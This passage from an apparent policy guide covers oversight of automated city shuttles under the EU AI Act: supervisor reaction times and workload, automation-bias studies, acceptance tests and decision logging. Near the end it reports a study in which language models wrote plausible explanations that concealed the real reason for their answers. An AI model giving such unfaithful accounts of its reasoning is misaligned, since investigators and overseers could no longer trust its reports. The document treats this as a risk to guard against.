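| Information | Camera views, the planned manoeuvre, warnings of faults | He must be able to monitor the system, notice abnormal behaviour and interpret its output correctly |
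| Skill | Knowing, for example, that the software is weaker at dusk | He must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and stay aware that people over-rely on machines; the deployer must choose competent, trained people |
| Authority | Permission to stop a shuttle without asking a manager | He must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output; the deployer must give him the authority |
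| Manageable load | A number of shuttles and requests that he can handle | Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the deployer must support him, but the Act gives no limit |

Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For everything else, the provider and deployer must decide how much time and attention supervision needs.

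Article 14 does not apply directly to the shuttles. The city can copy its contents into the contract, but will have to set the time limits in seconds and the number of shuttles per supervisor itself. Anyone buying AI for a medical device or a lift should check the rules again after August 2027. By then, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the European Commission must specify where product-safety rules that protect people equally well may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15.

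### The time budget

Suppose the maker asks the city to raise the shuttles' speed limit from 25 to 30 km/h. A shuttle's cameras show an obstacle 40 metres ahead, and the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s², because braking much harder could throw standing passengers to the floor. The time left before braking must begin is:

speed = 30 ÷ 3.6 = 8.33 m/s

braking distance = 8.33² ÷ (2 × 3) = 11.6 m

distance left before braking = 40 − 11.6 = 28.4 m

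time left before braking = 28.4 ÷ 8.33 = 3.4 s

The supervisor has less than the full 3.4 seconds. With the delays assumed below, which a real company would measure, a stop order takes effect after 3.0 seconds.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The picture reaches the control room | 0.3 |
| The supervisor notices the obstacle and recognises it | 1.5 |
| He decides and presses the stop button | 0.7 |
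| The order reaches the shuttle | 0.2 |
| The brakes take hold | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 |

He therefore has 0.4 seconds to spare if he is already looking at the right picture. If he is watching another shuttle, and hearing the alarm and changing screens takes him two more seconds, the brakes take hold after 5.0 seconds. The shuttle would cover 41.7 metres in that time, so it hits the obstacle at full speed. At 25 km/h, he has 4.6 seconds instead of 3.4. The same late order would still end in a collision, but at about 15 km/h, which is a good reason to keep the lower limit.

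Hazards on a city street also often appear closer than 40 metres. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h, braking must begin within 0.4 seconds. Transmitting the video and the stop order takes 0.5 seconds, even before adding the supervisor's reaction time.

The shuttle must therefore stop itself, and the contract should not make the supervisor answerable for stopping it in time. The automatic brake should respond to the position and movement of any object, regardless of how the driving software classifies it, because that classification failed in November. The supervisor can keep a stop button for problems that leave more time to react, such as smoke in the cabin or a shuttle heading towards a flooded street.

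The supervisor is well placed to decide when a stopped shuttle should drive on. He can look through every camera, speak to the passengers and take a minute to decide, and waiting usually causes only a delay. But stopping is not safe everywhere. The maker has to define where a shuttle may stop, and a shuttle that halts on tram tracks needs a rule for clearing them without waiting for the supervisor.

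### The load

If each of the five shuttles needs three minutes of help an hour, the supervisor is occupied for

5 × 3 ÷ 60 = 0.25

or 25% of the time. A manager who sees that figure might conclude that he could handle three times as many. But the requests do not queue up neatly. When one shuttle requests help, the other four are using 12 minutes of his hour between them, so there is roughly a 20% chance that it has to wait. With ten shuttles, he would be busy half the time and a request would have to wait in about 45% of cases.

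Helping the shuttles also leaves the supervisor less time to watch them. He has 12 minutes an hour for each shuttle and now spends three of them helping it, which leaves nine for watching it drive. His coverage falls from 20% to 15%. At the detection and remediation rates assumed earlier, he now prevents about 11 of every 100 hazards that the software does not handle, down from 14.

The average also understates the supervisor's workload in the busiest hour. If a burst water main closes a street, all five shuttles may stop within a minute of each other. If the supervisor spends one minute on each, the last waits four minutes. In November, a single fainting passenger took his attention away from the other four shuttles. The operating company should therefore plan for the busiest hour it can reasonably expect, have a second person on call, and make sure that a shuttle can wait safely for as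 long as the queue might last.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

Too little work also causes problems. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, had only one vehicle to watch. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how a machine that does most of the work makes its operators less engaged, more dependent on it and less practised at doing the work themselves.

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analyses 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, leaving out four interviews in German. Tesla tells these drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to act and accept responsibility. The researchers treated these instructions as a test of tracing because they describe what the responsible person has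 to know, be able to do and accept.

| Tesla's requirement | What drivers described | Drivers who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands on it | 39 |
| | One hand on it | 13 |
| | It depends on the driving mode | 16 |
| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | It depends on the driving mode | 26 |
| | Highways, where some paid less attention | 7 |
| Ready to act | Keeping control of the steering wheel | 19 |
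| | Keeping control of the pedals | 10 |
| | It depends on the driving mode | 28 |
| Accepting responsibility | Agreeing that the driver is responsible | 19 |

The drivers knew the rules, and no contrary view of responsibility was common enough for the researchers to list, but their behaviour still varied. They were generally more relaxed with Autopilot, which some said they trusted more, than with the test software. One had stopped paying full attention on familiar roads after getting comfortable with the system. Others found that resting a hand on the wheel or jiggling it occasionally would silence the car's reminders. Making a control room supervisor press a key every ten minutes to prove he is awake would encourage the same habit.

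The numbers are counts of interviewees who mentioned something, so they do not show what share of Tesla drivers behave that way. The interviewers recruited mostly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had picked the users of the test software partly by their safety scores. People may also be reluctant to admit to an interviewer that they break the rules. The interviews are good evidence that a driver can accept responsibility for a car and still stop watching the road, but they can't show how quickly the driver would react if the car failed.

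An experiment is more useful for reaction times. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road and had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Participants could only steer. They drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four in each of two steering modes.

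Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and the driver could feel the automation's force through it. Under traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely, and it regained control gradually after the driver let go. In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might fail and that they had to intervene if it did.

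Participants reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, by a large margin of 1.33 standard deviations. Under shared control, they also kept a greater margin before a collision and needed less force at the wheel. Part of the difference in reaction times could come from the measurement, because the researchers registered a reaction under shared control when the driver's force opposed the automation, and under traded control when control changed hands. The result still makes sense, since a driver who is already steering has less to do before correcting the car.

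After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much control they felt they had, how well they and the car understood each other, and how responsible they felt. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control (p = 0.014), the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. Complacency, one explanation they considered, does not fit because people both felt more in control and reacted faster under shared steering. Another possibility is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control.

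The finding is fragile because the researchers tested 15 expected links between behaviour and ratings at the 5% level, so about one could appear significant by chance, and only one turned out as predicted. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood him, although the car was only following a pre-recorded path and had no understanding of any driver. Participants also felt highly responsible in both modes. Apparently, telling them that they were responsible was enough to produce this feeling, even though the system could make the duty hard to fulfil.

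George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method and warn against generalising from them. The participants were students and researchers at one university, aged 23 to 36. Risk feels different in a simulator, the experiment lasted about 90 minutes, and nobody could brake. Neither steering mode was state of the art, and traded control lacked the audible warnings a real car might give. They also point out that feeling in control does not show that a person is in control. That is reason enough for the shuttle company not to accept a satisfaction survey of supervisors as proof that the control room works.

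### What approval catches

Even with an automatic brake, the supervisor has to approve some manoeuvres, such as crossing into the other lane to pass a stopped van. Suppose the shuttles propose 1,000 of these and 10 are unsafe. The supervisor refuses 60% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
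| Total | about 56 | about 944 | 1,000 |

His review cuts the number of unsafe manoeuvres from ten to four, which is a useful reduction but does not make an unsafe system safe. If the three minutes of help per shuttle consist of three one-minute requests, he answers 15 requests an hour, and an unsafe manoeuvre goes ahead about once every 17 hours, though not all of these would injure someone.

About 50 of the supervisor's 56 refusals delay a shuttle unnecessarily, and his manager hears about each of these delays from annoyed passengers. An unsafe request arrives about once every seven hours. If the company scores supervisors by the percentage of correct decisions, he gets 95%, while a colleague who approves everything without looking gets 99%. The company therefore has to score decisions on unsafe requests separately from decisions on safe ones.

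Better software makes the supervisor's job harder. If an update reduces unsafe proposals to one in 1,000, the supervisor will see one about every 67 hours of work and in that time will still refuse about 50 sound ones. He would need unusual discipline to keep checking carefully.

### Whether people notice wrong advice

The 60% in the example is an assumption. Researchers have tested how well people do at such tasks, most often in medicine, where a doctor can accept or reject the software's suggestion. They study automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which human-factors researchers first described in aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered aviation, medicine and the military and traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention.

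In an early experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice.

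In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that such policies can then make a faulty tool look acceptable. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI at the task. If the same is true of the shuttles, the company should find out which manoeuvres people judge better than the software does and have the supervisor review those.

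More recent trials have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received correct advice.

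The training therefore did not protect them fully. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so some of the difference may come from the help that advice gave. An unbiased supervisor who lost a useful alarm would also do worse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 46 physicians answer each question alone before showing them the AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy then rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%), close to the figure assumed for the supervisor.

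Physicians resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the impression of support at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, a request that reads "Pass stationary vehicle? Oncoming lane clear" may be more dangerous than one that omits "Oncoming lane clear", because a supervisor may accept the reassurance instead of looking at the lane.

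Other studies report much smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy got worse after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. A buyer told that "automation bias was below 1%" should ask how often the AI was wrong.

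People can also rely on AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and related biases in ten of them, but also clinicians who dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little. People's stated trust in an AI is a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

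Some remedies have limited effect. Experience helped in several studies, but it did not protect the very experienced radiologists. Explanations may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm done by biased AI recommendations. Simply warning people has mixed results, though a company might think it satisfies the part of Article 14 about over-reliance. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by the proportion of dark cells. On the images where the AI was wrong, the error rate was 4% for participants without AI, 35% for those with AI, and 32% for those with AI and a warning. In a later phase, the warning helped more, with error rates of 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

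Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The control room could therefore show the supervisor the camera views first, have him mark anything that is moving, and only then display the proposed manoeuvre. This would add a few seconds to each request, which is acceptable while the shuttle is stationary.

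A second opinion may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design with planted errors among 72 physicians. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. They received both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. For the shuttles, the equivalent would be a separate detection system that marks a request red when it registers movement in the other lane.

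All of these medical studies are limited as evidence about a control room, because a doctor reading a written case has minutes to think, while a supervisor watching a moving picture may have seconds. They give reason to suspect that the supervisor will miss a substantial share of unsafe requests, but only a test on his own screens can show how many.

### The acceptance test

The operating company should run such a test before the service opens, using faults it has planted. The city sets the pass marks in advance, because otherwise the company would be tempted to argue that whatever its supervisors achieved was good enough. The marks below are again assumptions for this example.

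| What the test covers | Planted fault | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | A dummy moves into the shuttle's path while the supervisor's screen is off | The shuttle stops short of it in all 300 runs |
| Restart | A person stands beside a stopped shuttle, visible only on a side camera | The supervisor refuses to restart in at least 18 of 20 cases |
| Approval | 20 unsafe requests among ordinary ones | He refuses at least 18, and no more than 10% of the sound ones |
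| Load | All five shuttles request help within a minute | Each waits in a safe place and gets an answer within six minutes |
| Lost connection | The tester cuts the link during a manoeuvre | The shuttle reaches a safe stop without help |

The test limits how many sound requests a supervisor can refuse, because otherwise a supervisor who refused everything would pass. The pass mark is 18 out of 20 unsafe requests caught. A supervisor who catches 60% of unsafe requests has only about a one in 280 chance of reaching it, one who catches 80% has a 21% chance, and one who catches 95% has a 92% chance. Requiring two rounds cuts the chance of passing to about 4% for the supervisor who catches 80%, and to about 85% for the one who catches 95%.

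Planting twenty faults in a single morning would make the test too easy, because the supervisor would soon expect them. Hiding them among 2,000 ordinary requests makes them as rare as real faults. At 15 requests an hour, the test then takes about 133 hours, or 17 eight-hour shifts. It should include several supervisors and the last hour of the night shift, because the city is approving the job rather than one talented person. Planted requests must never reach a real shuttle, so that no shuttle moves if a supervisor approves one by mistake.

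The faults should also resemble those the software actually produces. The maker's test results are a good source of examples, such as the cyclists the software recognised poorly at dusk. Scorers should not know which supervisor they are scoring, just as assessors in the Pakistani trial did not know which advice a physician had received. George and colleagues suggest that their method could also help assess remote operators, but warn that if the automation is badly designed, the test measures how well people cope with bad design.

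If supervisors fail the approval test, the company can improve the screens, reduce their workload or reorder the information, then test again. If they still fail, their approval should not count as a safeguard in the safety case. The maker then has to ensure the manoeuvre is safe without their approval, or the shuttle has to wait behind the van.

A pass applies only to the arrangement that the company tested. The contract should therefore require a new test after any change to the driving software, the control-room screens, the alarms or the number of shuttles per supervisor. Even an update that makes unsafe requests rarer needs a new test, because the supervisor may become less watchful. EU law's threshold for a "substantial modification" is too high for deciding when to retest. It covers only changes that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance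 or alter its intended purpose. A routine software update that the maker had planned might not meet that threshold, yet it could change which manoeuvres the shuttles propose and which errors the supervisor has to catch.

Between tests, the company should continue to plant a few faults in ordinary shifts and tell supervisors that it does so. This gives them a reason to look at each request. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) proposes that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Planted faults may partly sustain that perception without making the shuttles more dangerous.

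Provided that the company records what the supervisor saw and when he answered, it can also look for signs that approval has become routine:

- He answers faster than anyone could look at the pictures. If checking both cameras takes at least four seconds, an approval after two seconds was not a review.
- He refuses planted faults about as rarely as sound requests.
- His refusals dwindle towards zero although the software has not changed.
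- He stops opening the side cameras or asking passengers what they can see.
- Approvals come in quick bursts, especially after a queue or near the end of a shift.

None of these alone proves carelessness. A supervisor may answer quickly because the same delivery van stands in the same place every morning. The company should therefore compare his response times with those from the acceptance test. If his typical time has fallen from 12 seconds to three, it should run the approval test again within the week. It should also ask him why before considering discipline, because the cause may be a screen that loads slowly, a manager who complains about delays, or more requests than one person can read.

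## Choosing what the system must record

The operating company can compare the supervisor's response times only if it has recorded them, and the same applies to any other information an investigator might want about a shuttle. It is better to work out which data could answer the questions an investigator would ask after an accident than to take the easier course of keeping whatever the software already produces for its engineers.

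### The questions and the fields

The left-hand column of the table below lists what an investigator would ask after the November collision. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimal record of seven fields for each safety-relevant event in a robot or automated vehicle. These fields, numbered 1 to 7 in the table, describe the machine, so the city adds three more about the people. The entries are invented.

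| Question | Field | Entry for the collision |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | 1. Time | 17:42:08.4 |
| What did the shuttle sense? | 2. Reference to the stored sensor data | Front and left camera files |
| | 3. Estimated state of the surroundings | Fixed object, 6 metres ahead |
| What did the software propose? | 4. Proposed action | Continue the turn at 15 km/h |
| | 5. Action after safety checks | The same |
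| | 6. Operating mode | Automated |
| Which version was running? | 7. Model, software, firmware, calibration and hardware | Release 5.2, with the versions of all the other parts |
| What did the supervisor see and do? | 8. Contents of his screen | Cabin camera of another shuttle |
| | 9. His inputs, with times | None for this shuttle |
| Who approved the configuration? | 10. Reference to the approval | The manager's signature and the dusk test results |

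A record of the software's action can mislead unless it also includes the software's interpretation of the situation. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planning software then made it pull over when it should have stayed still. A record of the movement alone would show a vehicle pulling over after a collision, which sounds like correct behaviour.

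Fields 4 and 5 matter most when a failure causes no harm. If the driving software proposes to continue and an independent brake stops the shuttle, the final action alone looks like a success. The two fields together show that the software failed and the brake prevented harm, so the maker can learn about the fault before it injures anyone.

The version field has to cover more than the driving model. In a hypothetical case from Yang and colleagues, a robot still succeeds at 96% of its tasks after a camera firmware update, but its 99th-percentile control-cycle time rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit of 100. An investigator who knew only the model's version would conclude that nothing had changed.

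The control room must record what appeared on the supervisor's screen, because a shuttle's log can prove only that the shuttle sent a warning. The two logs also need synchronised clocks. Suppose the shuttle sends a warning at 17:42:06 and the control room records a stop order at 17:42:09. The supervisor seems to have taken three seconds to respond, but if the control room's clock is two seconds ahead of the shuttle's, he took only one.

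Field 10 connects the event to a decision made three weeks earlier. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar standard to decision records in general, counting a record as adequate only if someone can reconstruct both the decision and its context from it.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, the purpose is to make these systems traceable, check that they comply with the Act, and monitor them in use.

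According to the technical association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires the logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

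Article 12 has no list of fields for other systems. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding compliance gaps, supplies its own list: a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. The tool also checks for logs that people fill in by hand and logs with no link to the system's version. These checks are sensible, but they are not the wording of the law.

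The Act does not define "traceability" either, although Article 12 uses the word. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that the Act leaves the specification to a technical standard, but the European Commission's request for that standard refers back to the Act.

A log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 and still be of little use to anyone overseeing the system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that the human-oversight duty in Article 14 is a stronger basis for demanding records that people can interpret. An entry that reads "operator input: 1" shows that the supervisor pressed something. Unless it also identifies the request he was answering and the pictures he was shown, it can't help establish whether he had a real chance to refuse.

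Like the human oversight requirements, Article 12 does not apply directly to the shuttles, so the city has to write its record-keeping requirements into the contract.

### The two draft standards

Two standards under development give the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970, available in draft as *Artificial intelligence* (2025) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), describes logging for AI systems worldwide. CEN's draft prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), connects logging to the AI Act. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard is meant to supply the technical foundation and the European one to place it within EU law.

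ISO/IEC 24970 makes risk the basis for choosing what to log. The designer decides which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to record. The technical documentation must justify the criteria. A log entry can contain a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. The logging frequency may vary with the situation, so a shuttle might record its state ten times a second while moving and once a minute while parked.

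The draft also states that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. For the shuttles, a logging list fixed on opening day could omit the care-home stop whose passengers later complain. The company should review the list after the first months, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continual reassessment.

The European draft defines an event as a change of state or of a particular set of circumstances over time. A note extends this to an expected change that does not occur. This matters because accidents often depend on something that failed to happen. In November, the shuttle did not brake in time and no alarm reached the supervisor. To capture such events, the designer has to specify in advance what should happen and by when, so that the log can contain an entry such as "no answer to request after 10 seconds".

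The same draft defines traceability as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history", from specification to retirement. For Article 12 it has a narrower meaning. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the November collision, release 5.2 was the approved version and was driving on an approved street, so an investigator could confirm both points and still not know why the cyclist was hurt.

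The provider must also choose a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose and to the harm it could cause. One criterion is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider has to keep the logs until people can identify and attribute the harm. The effects of a wrong radiation dose, for example, may take years to appear.

prEN 18229-1 groups the events to log by purpose, with a separate set for remote biometric identification. The examples in the right-hand column apply the groups to the shuttles.

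| Purpose of the record | Possible shuttle event |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations that may mean the system presents an unacceptable risk | The software changes its classification from "fixed object" to "cyclist" within braking distance |
| Analysing other hazards to health, safety or fundamental rights | A shuttle skips the stop outside the care home |
| Detecting a possible substantial modification | The shuttle starts operating on a type of street that the maker never assessed |
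| Monitoring after sale | An emergency stop, with the light and weather |
| Helping the deployer to monitor operation | A request for approval, the answer, or a lost connection |

Neither standard is final. Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 ended on 10 February 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it at that stage. The European draft is one stage behind. Its 12-week enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, opened on 28 May 2026 according to the Serbian standards institute ISS (2026) and ran until 20 August according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

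CEN plans to publish EN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. If it keeps to these dates, providers of the first high-risk systems will have about six months before their duties begin on 2 December 2027. Following a standard will carry a legal advantage only after the European Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it. From then on, an authority must prove that a provider who followed the standard does not comply with the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For now, a supplier who advertises "compliance with EN 18229-1" is referring to a draft that may change.

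### Crash snapshots and decision logs

Other industries have recorded accidents for decades, and their devices show how much depends on the question a recorder is meant to answer.

| Recorder | What it keeps | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Many measurements of the aircraft and its controls, over at least the last 25 hours | How the aircraft flew and how its systems responded |
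| Cockpit voice recorder | The crew's speech and other cockpit sounds | What the crew noticed, discussed and decided |
| Event data recorder in a car | Speed, braking and similar measurements for a few seconds around a crash | How the car moved before and during the impact |
| Data storage for automated driving | Times at which the automation started, stopped or handed over control | Whether the person or the automation was driving |
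| Full decision log | The ten fields above, throughout the journey | What the software and the people did, and on what information |

The storage requirement for automated driving comes from UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. Yang and colleagues note that it requires timestamped records of when the system was active, when control changed hands and when somebody overrode the system. These records help to settle disputes between drivers and manufacturers over whether the driver or the car was at fault. A shuttle has no driver, so the same record for the November collision would add nothing to what is already known, which is that the automation was in control and nobody intervened.

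A car's event data recorder might not even have saved the collision. Such recorders commonly store data after the vehicle's speed changes by 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Suppose that the shuttle weighs 3,000 kg, that the cyclist and her bicycle weigh 90 kg, and that the shuttle is travelling at 15 km/h. If it carries her along after the impact, its speed falls by

15 × 90 ÷ (3,000 + 90) = 0.44 km/h

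which is far below the threshold. A contract that relies on a crash recorder should therefore require another trigger, such as a contact sensor in the bumper.

Even with such a trigger, the last five seconds of speed and braking would show only that the shuttle drove at a steady 15 km/h and braked too late. A dirty camera, a failed brake controller or a misclassified cyclist could produce that record. The decision log distinguishes these causes because it includes the camera images, how the software interpreted them and the commands it sent to the brakes. It also covers the minutes before the snapshot, when the supervisor turned to the passenger who had fainted.

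### Tying an agent's actions to a person

The records become harder to design when software agents take over work in the control room. Suppose the operating company lets one agent manage the timetable. That agent instructs a second agent to save time, and the second sends a shuttle past a school at closing time. Both agents use an account called "operations", so the log entry is "operations changed route 4". Nobody can tell which agent made the change or whose instruction it was following.

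Shared and poorly tracked accounts are a growing problem. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) estimates that organisations have more than 80 machine identities for every human one. Agents also pass tasks and credentials to other agents, often without any reliable check of which agent is trusting which.

A tool history made for debugging doesn't fill this gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a log which proves that an agent sent a message, but not which user's request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. For the shuttle service, each action by an agent therefore needs an entry with:

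- the identity and version of the agent
- the person for whom it acted, and what she asked for
- the permission it used, with its limits and expiry date
- any other agent that passed it the task
- the tool it used, what it entered and what came back
- any policy check, override or human review

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) calls for the fifth item so that engineers can diagnose and contain a misfire. The other items let an investigator trace the rerouted shuttle back to the manager who asked for a faster timetable, and check whether she had ever allowed route changes.

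Small gaps in the log add up over a chain of handovers. If the log has a 95% chance of capturing each handover, independently of the others, an investigator can follow only 0.95³, or about 86%, of actions through three handovers. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed set of tests for robots and similar systems, includes measures of how often the records identify the right person and how many links are missing. The city's inspector, who already picks shuttle actions at random and asks who decided them, could include 50 agent actions in the sample.

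The AI Act gives little help in choosing what to record. Its documentation and record-keeping rules for high-risk systems never use the words "agent" or "orchestration", according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

### Measuring whether the trace is complete

Yang and colleagues propose a measure of trace completeness that a buyer can use before accepting a system. An inspector takes a sample of safety-critical events, lists the fields needed to reconstruct each one, and counts those that are present and that have passed a check for tampering:

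C_trace = fields present and verified ÷ fields required

with both counts added up over all the sampled events. For the November collision there are ten required fields. If the control room never stored the contents of the supervisor's screen, the result is

C_trace = 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90

Yang and colleagues want a score of exactly 1 before release because one missing field barely lowers the score in a large sample, however important that field is. With 20 events of ten fields each and the same single omission, the score is 199 ÷ 200 = 0.995, yet the missing field is the one that could show whether the supervisor had any chance to prevent the injury.

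A supplier can also raise the score by shortening the list of required fields. If the list contains only the seven fields about the machine, the collision scores 7 ÷ 7 = 1, even though the record contains nothing about the supervisor or the manager. The city should therefore write the list itself. It should also choose the events from a source other than the log, such as faults planted by a tester, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include events the log missed.

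Yang and colleagues pair the measure with an incident-replay drill that has a preset time limit. For example, the operating company might give an engineer who was not present the records of a staged near miss and four hours to answer the investigator's questions. The drill can expose problems that counting fields would not, such as a sensor file that nobody can open or a version number that matches no stored software.

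### Why a complete record is not an explanation

With all ten fields present, the investigator knows that release 5.2 classified the cyclist as a fixed object, but not why. The cause could be the low light, the shape of a loaded bicycle, a change in the training data, or a combination of these. Yang and colleagues state that trace completeness doesn't measure the quality of an explanation or certainty about causes.

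To find causes, she has to change something and see what happens. She can run the stored camera pictures through the previous release. If it recognises the cyclist in time, the update probably made the difference. She can then brighten the pictures, or remove the bicycle's panniers from them, and run release 5.2 again. These tests require the original sensor data and a working copy of each release, which is why field 2 points to stored files. If the older release would have braked earlier, the later pictures would have looked different, so only a simulation or a staged test can show what would have followed.

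Some makers may offer a language model as a shortcut, to write a reason for each manoeuvre, such as "Continuing because the object ahead is stationary". The software may produce that sentence through a different process from the one that chose the manoeuvre. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

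Those models are old, and newer ones may describe their reasoning more faithfully, but an investigator can't assume that in a particular case. The company can keep the stated reason, labelled as an output, and use it to form hypotheses. If the stated reason is a stationary object, the investigator can remove the object from the image and see whether the shuttle behaves differently.

A record is also not enough for some of the judgements people will want to make from it. It can show that the supervisor had four seconds and one blurred picture, but not whether he had a fair chance to intervene. That depends on what a trained person can do in four seconds, which the company has to learn from the acceptance test.

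### What recording costs

Most of the recorded data is video. Suppose each shuttle runs 12 hours a day, writes 20 kilobytes of decision data a second, and has six cameras that together produce 3.75 megabytes a second. The five shuttles then generate about 4 gigabytes of decision data and 810 gigabytes of video a day.

The company can keep the decision data in full and save video only around important events. Saving one minute for each of the 180 daily requests for approval takes about 41 gigabytes a day, or 5% of the total. But a shuttle that misclassifies a cyclist as a fixed object and narrowly misses her sends no request. The company should therefore also save video after hard braking or contact, plus one randomly chosen minute per shuttle per hour. The random minutes add about 14 gigabytes a day. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes a comparable scheme of lightweight,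 sampled and full records.

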